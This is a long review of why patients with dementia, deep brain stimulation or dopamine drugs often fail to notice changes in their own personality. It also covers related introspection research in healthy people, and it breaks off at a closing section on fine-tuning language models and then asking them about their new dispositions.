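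It is harder to exclude the possibility that the patients were flattering themselves. The illness had made them worse company, so a flattering self-description would resemble their earlier personality. But patients who were flattering themselves should also have rated themselves more favourably than their relatives remembered them being before the illness. They did so on warmth and coldness, by about five points, but rated themselves slightly less favourably on assurance, sociability, aloofness and submissiveness. Flattery might account for some of the gap but probably not for most of it.

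Patients might also describe an ordinary, pleasant person because they have lost any specific picture of themselves. Averages alone cannot rule this out, since the premorbid personalities of twelve people may well average out to something ordinary. Ruling it out would require individual patients whose self-ratings match their own past personalities. Rankin and colleagues show the full profile of one such patient. The patient's self-rating and the relative's rating of the patient's past personality fell at almost the same point on the circle of traits, among the outgoing ones. The relative's rating of the patient's present personality was nearly opposite, among the aloof ones.

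A patient who knew about the change and wanted to hide it would describe their earlier self, as would a patient who was unaware of it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a questionnaire. They need laboratory tests of whether people register their own errors.

The Alzheimer's patients' self-ratings were out of date on only some traits. The patients had not noticed becoming more submissive and less sociable, and their self-ratings on both traits closely matched the premorbid description. Their assurance had fallen by about 17 points, and their self-ratings reflected most of that drop. A person can evidently recognize some changes in their personality while still describing other traits as they were years earlier.

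### Insight as a diagnostic sign

In 1998, specialists agreed on diagnostic criteria that made early loss of insight a core feature of frontotemporal dementia. Doctors had often seen patients whose behaviour had changed drastically and who seemed unaware of it. As Rankin and colleagues observe, such patients may have no significant cognitive deficits at first, so the criterion had to mean unawareness of changes in behaviour and personality.

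The study selected its 12 frontotemporal patients by the 1998 criteria, so doctors had already judged them to lack insight before anyone gave them a questionnaire. This selection partly explains the size of the discrepancy. It doesn't explain why the patients' descriptions of themselves matched their premorbid personalities, because nothing in the criteria required patients to describe their earlier selves.

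The revised 2011 criteria for bvFTD do not list loss of insight. Their behavioural features are disinhibition, apathy or inertia, loss of sympathy or empathy, repetitive or ritualistic behaviour, and changes in eating. Saxon and colleagues selected their patients by these criteria and still found very large discrepancies between patients' and relatives' accounts. Because the criteria did not select for poor insight, this result is stronger evidence that bvFTD impairs it.

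Doctors judged insight by interview and had no agreed way to measure it, which Rankin and colleagues set out to provide. Insight is also a poor way to tell one dementia from another. Both weaknesses probably counted against it as a criterion.

The second weakness is that most dementia patients have some degree of unawareness, so it is of limited use for telling which dementia they have. *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* (Tondelli, Galli and colleagues, 2021) reports on 148 patients in the Italian province of Modena, 91 of whom had developed dementia before the age of 65. A clinician interviewed the patient and the caregiver separately, then scored the patient's awareness of the reason for the visit, their cognitive problems, their difficulties in daily life and the progression of the illness. At the first visit, 83.5% of the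 early-onset patients and 78.9% of the late-onset patients had some degree of unawareness. About three and a half years later, nearly all of them did.

On a scale of insight from 0 (full) to 8 (none), early-onset patients with frontotemporal dementia averaged 5.4 at the first visit, and those with Alzheimer's disease averaged 3.2. The late-onset figures were almost the same. Patients with bvFTD and those with an unusual form of Alzheimer's disease that affects the frontal lobes scored worst. Tondelli and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, which suggests that loss of insight depends more on the location of the damage than on the disease that causes it.

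Unawareness also increased over time even when the researchers controlled for scores on a general test of mental function. This is some evidence that general mental decline is not the only reason patients lose insight. But the scale mostly measures awareness of being ill, so it provides little evidence about whether patients know that their desires have changed.

Among the early-onset patients, those with less insight at the first visit tended to be more apathetic later. Tondelli and colleagues give two possible reasons. Damage to the frontal lobes may affect awareness before motivation, or people who do not see their growing limitations may never look for other things to do and so lose interest.

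### Who notices first

Saxon and colleagues asked the caregivers of the 20 patients with both dementia and motor neurone disease which symptoms they had noticed first. Eleven named changes in the patient's mind or behaviour, six named physical symptoms, and three had noticed both together. But 13 of these patients had gone first to a motor neurone disease clinic and seven to a dementia clinic. So in several families, someone noticed a mental change early, but the physical symptoms determined which specialist the patient saw first.

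Families have less evidence of illness when the patient has no physical symptoms. In Saxon and colleagues' study, patients with bvFTD alone had been ill for an average of five years when tested, compared with three years for those who also had motor neurone disease, though the illness also progresses faster in the second group. Even when a family seeks help, the first doctor may look for the wrong illness. Rankin and colleagues cite a study in which seven of 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia had first seen a psychiatrist.

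The Modena figures allow a rough estimate of the delay between first symptoms and first clinic visit for dementia in general. At recruitment, the early-onset patients had been ill for about five and a half years and had first come to the clinic about three years before, so the delay averaged about two and a half years. For the late-onset patients it was a little under two years. Tondelli and colleagues suspect that poor insight lengthens the delay, especially in younger patients, but they did not test this. Younger patients may also wait longer because few people expect dementia at 55.

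### Brain stimulation, before and after

In dementia, nobody knows exactly when the change began, so relatives have to rely on memory for what the patient was like before. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease starts on a known date, so researchers can question patients and relatives before and after it.

Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, assessed 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives also completed one of the questionnaires, on the patients' impulsive behaviour. The relatives' average score for lack of premeditation, meaning acting without thinking ahead, rose from 20.8 to 24.5. The patients' average rose from 22.2 to 23.5, an increase that was not statistically significant. Pham and colleagues take this to mean that relatives were more sensitive to the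 change than patients.

The evidence for that reading is weak. Only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed this questionnaire both times. The patients' scores moved in the same direction as the relatives', and after three months the two averages were one point apart. Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between patients and relatives on any part of the questionnaire. They also ran 17 before-and-after tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance.

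The patients did rate themselves as less persistent than before on a different questionnaire. The cause is uncertain too, because there was no comparison group and doctors had roughly halved the patients' Parkinson's medication after surgery. If stimulation does weaken insight, the effect in this study is tiny compared with the one in bvFTD.

Perhaps the patients had changed too little to notice. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021), Wilt, Merner and colleagues reviewed the research and found very little evidence that stimulation changes any personality trait. Most studies reported no change or mixed results. But most samples were so small that only strong effects could be detected, and only one study was a randomised trial.

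But most of those studies relied on patients' descriptions of themselves. If stimulation changed people and also kept them from noticing, such studies would find no change. A negative result from self-reports is good evidence only if there is already reason to trust them. This does not make hidden change likely. Wilt and colleagues call for studies that combine the views of patients, caregivers and clinicians.

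Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, are more sceptical still. They cite the ethicist Frédéric Gilbert and his colleagues, who found that 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes after stimulation, but only eight of these gave significant evidence for them. Kubu and colleagues think many reported changes are either effects of Parkinson's disease itself or side effects that doctors can remove by adjusting the device. They don't consider a temporary side effect a change of personality.

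That distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to have the operation, but less to the question of insight. Even a temporary side effect changes what a person wants and does while it lasts, and we can still ask whether the person notices the change.

Kubu and colleagues also asked patients to rank their goals for treatment, such as working or going to a grandson's football games. The rankings shifted only slightly after surgery, and the shifts were not significantly related to how much the treatment had helped. Kubu and colleagues infer that stimulation did not change what the patients valued most. The rankings are more direct evidence about motives than a personality questionnaire is, although the patients were again the only source.

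One of the patients they quote noticed at once that they were not themselves, and knew it was because a doctor had turned the stimulation up that same day. The patient contrasted this with medication, describing "the drugs which creep up on you". This is one person's remark, but it suggests that some of the differences between conditions arise because a change over an afternoon is easier to notice than one over five years, since the person can compare themselves with how they were that morning.

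Interviews with relatives add detail that questionnaires miss. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023) combines nine interview studies with 117 caregivers, most of them spouses. Many felt that nobody had prepared them for changes in behaviour. One described her husband talking without pause and ringing people to say he would pick them up in ten minutes. This stopped when the neurologist changed the stimulator's settings. She had not known that the settings could have this effect.

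Some caregivers welcomed the results and felt that they had their old partner back, while others were afraid or angry. Caregivers also disagreed about what caused the new behaviour. In one of the nine studies, many spouses thought it expressed the patient's real or younger personality. Those who had seen the behaviour change along with the device's settings were more likely to blame the device. Timing apparently helped relatives identify the cause, just as it had helped the patient who noticed the change the same day.

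### Gambling and hypersexuality on dopamine drugs

Most people with Parkinson's disease take drugs that replace the brain chemical dopamine or drugs that mimic it, called dopamine agonists. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop or binge on food compulsively, or develop an excessive interest in sex. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders. *Validation of the questionnaire for impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (Probst, Winter and colleagues, 2014) cites the largest survey, which found such a disorder in 14% of patients on medication and 17% of those on dopamine agonists.

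According to *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, researchers link these disorders to overstimulation of the mesolimbic pathways, which are important for reward. Kubu and colleagues add that the behaviour typically subsides when doctors reduce or stop the drug. So the change in desire comes from altered signalling, not from the death of brain tissue, even though Parkinson's disease itself does destroy tissue.

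The US prescribing information for dopamine agonists warns that patients may not recognise such behaviour as abnormal, and tells doctors to ask patients or their caregivers specifically about new urges. The warning is only about recognising the behaviour as abnormal, and a man can know that he gambles more than he used to and still see nothing wrong with it. In interviews collected by Cavallieri and colleagues, one wife described a husband like this, who gambled by telephone after deep brain stimulation. He did not deny it but regarded it as his own business, while she feared for their bank account.

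As with the schoolteacher, asking him how much he had bet that month might have worked better than asking whether anything was wrong. The warning is therefore at least as much a reason to ask about particular behaviours as a reason to doubt what patients say.

Relatives are not always better placed to answer than patients. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, drew on reports from both patients and caregivers, with good reason. A spouse may see the bank statements but cannot observe an urge that the patient resists, and may not know about an affair or a secret account. The patient knows about these but may be too ashamed to mention them. When the two reports differ, the cause could be the patient's lack of insight, the patient's secrecy or the relative's ignorance.

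### How far to trust the relatives

Every discrepancy score uses the informant's account as the standard. Rankin and colleagues defend this on the grounds that other people can see social behaviour, and that close relatives' ratings of a dementia patient's personality tend to agree with one another. This agreement is some reassurance that the ratings are accurate, but members of one family can also agree because they share the same mistake.

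Exhaustion and low mood are the most obvious sources of error in relatives' accounts. Earlier research on Alzheimer's disease found that the strain of caring biases how relatives describe a patient's personality, but it is less clear how far this applies to other dementias. Many caregivers are under strain. In one study that Cavallieri and colleagues reviewed, more than half of the caregivers rated their own well-being as negative a year after their partner's brain surgery, and these caregivers were more depressed and anxious than the rest.

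Strain does not always raise caregivers' ratings, however. In the study *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, a psychiatrist and a neurologist identified the patients who had developed psychiatric symptoms because of stimulation. Six weeks after surgery, burden had risen significantly more among these patients' caregivers than among the others, but the two groups did not differ in how their ratings of the patients' impulsiveness had changed. Either the symptoms had little to do with impulsiveness, or the questionnaires missed a change that was burdening the caregivers.

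Rankin's comparison groups also count against strain as the main explanation. Relatives of Alzheimer's patients are under heavy strain too, but the gap between their accounts and the patients' was much smaller than in frontotemporal dementia. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because early Alzheimer's disease may strain a marriage less than a partner's sudden coldness does.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the dementia studies. The relatives described the earlier person from memory, after the diagnosis, and a woman whose husband has become cold may remember him as more affectionate than he was. That would exaggerate the change and therefore the discrepancy. In Rankin's data, though, the patients' independent self-ratings resembled the relatives' memories. If two people disagree about the present but give similar accounts of the past, those accounts are probably not far wrong,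 unless the couple had long shared a rosy view of the past. Ratings collected before the change, as in the Oslo study, avoid this problem.

Relatives may also measure change from a different starting point. One wife told interviewers that she and her husband had been a perfect couple while he was ill with Parkinson's disease. After brain stimulation he wanted to go out and meet people, and she wished he were "always nice and docile" again. She was comparing him with the sick man she had looked after, while he may have been comparing himself with the man he was before the illness. She would report a large change and he might report a return to normal, and both could be correct. A discrepancy score would count this difference as a loss of insight on his part.

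The same difficulty arises over causes. Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021) interviewed 19 patients and 17 family caregivers for *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, one of the nine interview studies. They think relatives are sometimes more sensitive to changes than patients are, but they also found that Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it affect personality and behaviour, as stimulation can. So a relative who correctly sees that someone has changed may still attribute the change to the wrong cause. The patient who traced a change to that day's adjustment had a better explanation than many of the spouses did.

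Evidence from outside the family supports the relatives' accounts of bvFTD. Of the 23 bvFTD patients in Saxon and colleagues' study, 19 had both a decline in everyday functioning and brain scans showing shrinkage in the frontal or temporal lobes. As a group, the 23 patients also did far worse than healthy people at recognising emotions in faces and at holding back an automatic response. Their own ratings of apathy and disinhibition imply that they had not changed at all, which would be strange for people with such deficits. Informants' errors may inflate the 37-point gap, but they are unlikely to have created it. For brain stimulation, the gap is so small that the same errors could account for all of it.

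When a patient and a relative disagree and neither is clearly right, an independent record would help. *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms* describes five patients with Parkinson's disease. Researchers recorded their activity with sensors and assessed their psychiatric symptoms after brain stimulation. A sensor could confirm that a man has started getting up at three in the morning, but not whether he is restless, happy or gambling.

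## Laboratory tests of why people miss changes in themselves

In a laboratory test, the experimenter can count a patient's errors and ask about each one within seconds, without relying on a relative's judgement. But nearly all of these tests concern abilities, such as remembering words, rather than desires.

### Noticing errors and predicting scores

O'Keeffe, Murray and colleagues tested 35 patients and 20 healthy controls in Ireland for *Loss of insight in frontotemporal dementia, corticobasal degeneration and progressive supranuclear palsy* (2007). Fourteen patients had frontotemporal dementia, 11 of them the behavioural variant. Another 11 had corticobasal degeneration and 10 had progressive supranuclear palsy, two rarer degenerative diseases that impair movement and affect the frontal lobes or their connections. The controls were the patients' caregivers, mostly their spouses.

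The team measured general self-knowledge by comparing patients' accounts of themselves with their test results and a relative's ratings. To test whether patients noticed errors as they happened, the team used two monotonous computer tasks. In one, the digits 1 to 9 appeared repeatedly in order, and participants had to click for every digit except 3. In the other, the letters X and Y alternated, and participants had to not click when a letter repeated. Anyone who clicked at the wrong moment was supposed to say "hit", and the score was the share of these errors they reported. Participants also predicted their own scores on short tests, such as how many digits they would remember or how many words starting with a given letter they could think of in a minute.

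All three patient groups were less aware than the controls, and they did not differ from one another in general self-knowledge. All three overestimated how well they would do on the short tests, whereas the controls tended to underestimate themselves. The frontotemporal patients did worse than both other patient groups only in noticing errors.

That last result comes from few patients. The degrees of freedom imply that each comparison with another disease used 17 patients, although the team had recruited 24 or 25 for the two groups. Comparisons within the frontotemporal group used only seven or eight. Patients also had to remember the instruction to say "hit", so some may have noticed a slip and said nothing.

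O'Keeffe and colleagues found that only one of their other measures predicted how well patients noticed errors: the number of slips on the digit task, a test of sustained attention. Patients whose attention drifts may both make more slips and miss them, although the same task contributed to both scores. Relatives reported more behavioural problems in patients with poorer self-knowledge, but this link was partly built into the method, since the self-knowledge score also used the relatives' reports.

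### Judging a test just after taking it

Other patients with frontotemporal dementia judged their performance fairly well when the question was specific and came straight after the task. In *Metacognitive deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, Eslinger, Dennis and colleagues (2005) studied 27 such patients, along with 11 people with Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy adults. Twelve of the 27 mainly had social and planning problems, and the other 15 mainly had language problems.

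On questionnaires about everyday life, the 12 patients with social problems rated themselves significantly more favorably than their caregivers did in 10 of 17 areas. They also failed to acknowledge changes in 10 of the 12 areas where they were asked about change. The Alzheimer's patients overrated themselves in only two areas, memory and apathy. Apathy was the one area in which every patient group lacked awareness, so unawareness of lost motivation is not specific to bvFTD.

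The patients then named as many animals as they could in a minute, learned a list of ten words and tried to recall it ten minutes later. Before each task they marked a 20-centimetre line to show how well they expected to do, and afterwards they marked how well they thought they had done. Eslinger and colleagues set aside the marks made beforehand because they were too erratic, even among healthy people. Across all the frontotemporal patients, the marks made afterwards rose and fell with the actual scores on all three tasks. The 12 patients with social problems misjudged only one task.

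Eslinger and colleagues suggest that people can judge a task they have just finished more easily than their daily life, which requires piecing together many experiences from different times and places. If so, people should answer better when asked how a task just went than when asked whether they have changed.

However, a correlation shows only that patients who did worse rated themselves lower. They could all still have overrated themselves by a wide margin. A different test measured that margin without relying on a relative's judgment. Researchers gave tests of everyday skills to 10 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy people, and asked each to estimate their own percentile before and after the tests. The table gives the average gap between estimated and actual percentile.

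| Group | Gap before the task | Gap after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 27.2 | 28.3 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Doing the task did not correct the patients' estimates at all. The size of the gap is consistent with patients describing their former selves, because someone who used to be average and now performs near the bottom would overestimate their performance by about 50 points. But worse performance also leaves more room for overestimation, so these figures alone do not show that patients with frontotemporal dementia have a separate problem with insight.

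### How a self-description stops updating

O'Keeffe and colleagues interpret their results with the Cognitive Awareness Model, which they call the Conscious Awareness Model. In that model, a comparator checks current performance against a stored record of the person's abilities. When it finds a mismatch, it sends a signal to a system for conscious awareness, so the person realises that something is wrong, and memory then updates the record.

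Suppose a retired accountant adds up a restaurant bill wrongly. If her comparator has failed, she pays without noticing the mistake. The model's term for this is executive anosognosia. If the comparator works but its signal does not reach awareness, she may hesitate or look uneasy without being able to say why. Researchers call such reactions implicit awareness. *Self-awareness in Dementia* reports that people with dementia who have limited awareness of their performance can still react emotionally to a task, and persist longer when succeeding than when failing. In mnemonic anosognosia, memory fails to update the record, so the accountant sees her mistake and corrects it, but tells a friend the next day that she has always been good with figures.

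The phrase "petrified self" comes from *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2009), which proposed that people with the disease lack insight partly because their memory impairment stops them updating what they know about themselves. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) reviewed the evidence since then in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*. In the most informative experiment, people with Alzheimer's disease estimated their performance more accurately after a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as they had been before the test. In another study, training improved both patients' memory and their judgement of it, but they still predicted higher scores than they achieved.

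These patients had received the information and could use it briefly. Their older personal knowledge also tends to outlast recent memories, so that is what they have left to use. Lenzoni and colleagues warn against taking the metaphor literally, because people with mild Alzheimer's disease can still reflect on their life story and may worry more than healthy people about how they have changed.

This explanation suits bvFTD less well, because memory for events is relatively spared in that disease. The patients in Rankin's study described themselves as they had been before the illness, but this shows only that their self-description was out of date, which either a failed comparator or failed storage would produce. Sigala and colleagues likewise use the term "petrified self" for the failure to update, whatever the cause. They also describe people with brain injuries who can regulate their behaviour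 accurately in the moment but later return to their old beliefs about themselves.

The comparator does not explain everything either. It depends on planning, attention and self-control. Sigala and colleagues cite a review of traumatic brain injury in which 12 of 15 studies linked poor self-awareness to problems with these functions, while the other three found no link.

### Indifference and denial

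Two other explanations assume that the patient in some sense knows about the change. The patient may know but not care, which neurologists call anosodiaphoria, or may keep the knowledge out of mind because it is too painful, without deliberately lying. The four explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | Just after an error | When someone points out the change |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record, failed storage | Notices it and may correct their self-estimate | Accepts it, then reverts to the old description |
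| Failed comparator | Misses it | May accept it, but goes on missing new examples |
| Indifference | Notices it without embarrassment | Agrees and shows little concern |
| Motivated denial | Denies it but reacts to it indirectly | Resists, especially if the truth is painful |

*Mistakes, Too Few to Mention* (Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2017) tested the role of emotion directly in 17 patients with bvFTD, 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 35 healthy people. Participants had to press button 1 quickly when an X appeared on a screen. On a third of the trials, a beep followed, telling them to press button 2 instead, or to correct their mistake by pressing button 2 if they had already pressed button 1. The researchers recorded participants' faces and measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly.

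The bvFTD patients made the most errors but corrected 94% of them, which was not significantly different from the 99.4% in healthy people. Like the other groups, they slowed down after errors. But they showed almost none of the embarrassment or amusement that errors produced in the other groups, and their skin conductance did not rise. A sudden loud noise did raise their skin conductance normally, and errors still made them show negative emotions such as anger, so they did not lack reactions in general.

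Before the task, the bvFTD patients predicted that they would make fewer errors than they did. They made more errors than anyone else, yet afterwards they lowered their estimate further, and these later estimates were not detectably related to the true number. Scherling and colleagues conclude that the patients recognised their mistakes but gave them no emotional significance, and so had no reason to revise their view of themselves.

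This seems to contradict O'Keeffe's finding that such patients miss their errors, but in Scherling's task a beep signalled each error, while O'Keeffe's tasks gave no signal. A patient who pressed button 2 at every beep would have corrected every error without recognising any. The corrections alone are therefore weak evidence of awareness, although the slowing afterwards suggests that the patients registered something. Scherling's study also excluded anyone who corrected fewer than half of their errors, which would have removed the patients with the worst error monitoring.

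The emotional explanation has other gaps. Healthy people who reacted more strongly to their errors did not judge their performance more accurately. Scherling and colleagues think this is because healthy people remembered their errors well enough whether or not they reacted strongly. O'Keeffe and colleagues found no relation between noticing errors and any measure of emotional functioning, although patients who were poor at recognising emotions in faces also had worse self-knowledge and made worse predictions.

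Researchers tested indifference more directly by interviewing 12 patients with bvFTD and 12 with Alzheimer's disease about their illness. At first, the bvFTD patients were less aware of their illness and less concerned about it than the Alzheimer's patients. After the researchers corrected them, they were as aware as the Alzheimer's patients but no more concerned than before. If they had been merely indifferent, they should have acknowledged the illness from the start. They seem to have lacked both knowledge and concern, and the correction supplied only the knowledge. Some may also have just been agreeing with the interviewer after being corrected.

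The same feedback may not change how patients rate their own abilities. Scherling and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group in which bvFTD patients did not adjust their estimates even after the researchers told them exactly how they had done. Patients apparently find it easier to accept a diagnosis than to use a bad score to revise their opinion of themselves.

Sigala and colleagues discuss predictive coding, a theory that could connect indifference with a failed comparator. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what will happen and revises its beliefs when a prediction is wrong, but it weights each mismatch by how reliable the evidence seems. A patient could therefore detect an error but give it so little weight that their self-description stays the same. Sigala and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their version of the theory in people with brain injuries.

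The evidence for motivated denial comes mainly from stroke patients. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, 10% to 18% of patients with weakness on one side of the body after an acute stroke are completely unaware of it. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* argues that psychological defence is one of the causes. In some experiments, patients who denied their paralysis still reacted negatively when researchers alluded to it indirectly, which implies that some of the information was available to them. But these patients usually have damage on the right side of the brain, which affects the left side of the body, and it is hard to see why a paralysed left arm should be so much more painful to acknowledge than a paralysed right one. Doctors may miss some cases with damage on the left because it often impairs speech, but defence alone is still an unlikely explanation.

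If denial protected patients with dementia from distress, the least aware should be the least depressed. O'Keeffe and colleagues found the reverse for one kind of awareness. The more depressed patients were worse at predicting their scores. However, the patients rated their own depression, which is a problem in a study of whether their self-descriptions are accurate. Denial also can't explain unawareness of a changed desire unless the person finds the change painful, and a man who has become apathetic or fond of sweets may not find the change upsetting.

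The evidence supports different explanations for different diseases. Failed storage fits Alzheimer's disease best. Patients with bvFTD probably detect fewer errors and give less weight to the ones they do detect. Motivated denial may contribute to unawareness of paralysis, but there is little sign of it in bvFTD.

### Brain imaging and reward

Imaging studies may explain why a patient would give so little weight to evidence about themselves. In *Self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease relies on neural structures mediating reward-driven attention*, Shany-Ur, Lin and colleagues scanned 78 patients with various degenerative diseases and 46 healthy people. All of them rated their own daily living skills, thinking, emotional control and dealings with other people. Those who overestimated themselves tended to have less tissue in parts of the frontal lobes and in connected structures deeper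 in the brain.

These structures help direct attention towards things that matter for obtaining rewards. People cannot examine all the evidence about themselves, so the brain has to select what to attend to, such as a friend's hurt expression. If a disease alters what a person finds rewarding, it may also alter which evidence they attend to. Someone who no longer values affection would then have less reason to notice that they had become cold. In that case, the change in desires would contribute to the loss of insight, rather than the two arising separately from neighbouring injuries. A correlation between brain volume and questionnaire answers cannot establish this. Frontal damage also impairs planning and attention, and either impairment could produce the same correlation.

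Other imaging results are mixed. *Loss of Insight and Functional Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia* found the greatest loss of insight in patients whose disease mainly affected the right frontal lobe, and described many of them as indifferent rather than unaware. But Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, note that results differ depending on whether researchers ask about thinking, emotion or behaviour.

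In *Anosognosia in Dementia*, a study of brain blood flow in 72 patients, unawareness of cognitive problems was associated with reduced flow in the right anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of the frontal lobe, and in parts of the left temporal lobe. Unawareness of changes in behaviour and mood, which is closer to the question of changed desires, did not correlate with blood flow in any region. Patients averaged only 3.3 on the measure of this unawareness, compared with 18.1 for cognitive unawareness, so the questionnaire may have detected too little of it to reveal a correlation.

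### How healthy people explain their choices

All these studies compare patients with healthy people, but experiments suggest that even healthy people often infer their own motives and can get them wrong.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one demonstration, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

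Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general theories about what usually causes such choices. If so, an observer with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in 1977 by asking participants to judge a job applicant from a file and then say which details had influenced them. For most judgements, the participants' answers closely matched the guesses of outside observers but did not match the details' actual influence. Participants apparently had no privileged access to the causes of their judgements. The exception was judgements of intelligence, for which both participants and observers were accurate.

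Critics have questioned how much this proves. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers identified the real influences by comparing groups, but each participant had experienced only one version of the situation. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers might have examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the latest pair. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and a shopper who said the last pair had seemed better would have correctly named the immediate cause.

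Nisbett and Wilson's claim was also narrower than people often assume. They accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. On their view, a patient should be able to say that he wants sweets, even if he cannot say why. To say that he wants them more than he used to, he must also accurately remember how much he wanted them before.

Split-brain patients provide a clearer case of inference from incomplete information. Surgeons treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a young patient, P.S., two pictures at once. A chicken claw reached only the left half of his brain, and a snowy scene reached only the right. He then pointed to related pictures,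 choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of P.S.'s brain that produced this answer had no information about the snow. Like Delgado's patient who explained his turning head, P.S. gave a plausible reason for a movement whose cause he did not know. His reasoning was sound, and anyone who had seen only the claw and the shovel might have guessed the same. Only a few such patients have taken part in such experiments, and epilepsy had affected their brains for years before the surgery.

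### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

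Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter on the most generous count, which included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The reasons they gave for choices they had not made were about as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as earrings.

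Hall, Johansson and their colleagues later found the effect with other kinds of choice. In a supermarket in 2010, 180 shoppers tasted jams or smelled teas and picked a favourite. The researchers secretly switched it before the shoppers sampled it again, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In a 2012 study, 160 people filled in a survey of their moral views, and the researchers secretly reversed two of each person's answers. When participants read the statements back, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just given.

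Participants who reported nothing probably missed the swap, rather than noticing it and being too polite to say so. Johansson and colleagues asked them whether they would notice such a swap if someone tried it, and 84% said yes. People who had seen the trick and kept quiet would probably have admitted it then, though some may still have been embarrassed.

A more serious objection is that the choices hardly mattered to the participants. They may have only slightly preferred one stranger's face to another and quickly forgotten which one they had picked. In that case, the experiments show poor memory for trivial choices and are weaker evidence about how well people know their lasting motives. The moral survey only partly resolves this problem, since many people have no firm opinion on an abstract moral statement.

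Detection also depends heavily on the procedure. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps in those choices. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes with the right kind of attention. The interview may only have strengthened participants' memory of the face, but either way they had the necessary information and did not ordinarily use it.

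A false belief about a past choice can also change later choices. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose between the same faces a second time and tended to prefer the face they had been told they chose the first time. This differs from bvFTD, in which a person's preferences change but their self-description stays the same.

### Whether patients lose an ability or the information it needs

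If healthy people infer many of their motives, a patient may lack insight because they are making an ordinary inference from incomplete or outdated information, not because they have lost a special ability to look inward. Giving the patient complete, current information should restore insight if the inference still works, and do little if it does not.

Supplying information does help some patients. One woman who denied being paralysed after a stroke became aware of her paralysis when researchers showed her a video of herself. She could evidently draw the right conclusion once she saw herself as others did. The Alzheimer's patients whose estimates improved for less than an hour could also do this, until they lost the information.

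The evidence for bvFTD is less encouraging, because missing information cannot easily explain these patients' lack of insight. They remember events relatively well, and their families often tell them that they have changed. In the percentile test, their estimates became slightly worse after they had done the tasks themselves. They seem to have partly lost the tendency to treat a bad result as a reason to think differently about themselves.

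A better test would be to show patients a description or video of their own recent behaviour and tell them that it concerns someone else. If they judge this person to be cold or apathetic but still describe themselves as warm, they can infer these traits from behaviour but fail to do so for themselves. If they see nothing unusual in the behaviour, the disease has probably changed their standard of what is normal, and better information about themselves would not help.

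## Experiments that change a model's dispositions and then ask it about them

Researchers can change a language model's dispositions themselves, which doctors cannot do with a patient. They fine-tune the model on examples of a new behaviour, ask it about that behaviour in a separate conversation, and compare its answer with how it behaves in tests. They also keep the original model and can ask it the same questions, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory of what it was like before.

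Researchers have to ask in a new conversation because a model can describe whatever is in its context. If the context included examples of its own bad code, the model could infer from them that it writes bad code. Without such examples, the answer depends on the weights. The training examples also show the behaviour without describing it, so they give the model no description to repeat.

### Describing habits that training never named

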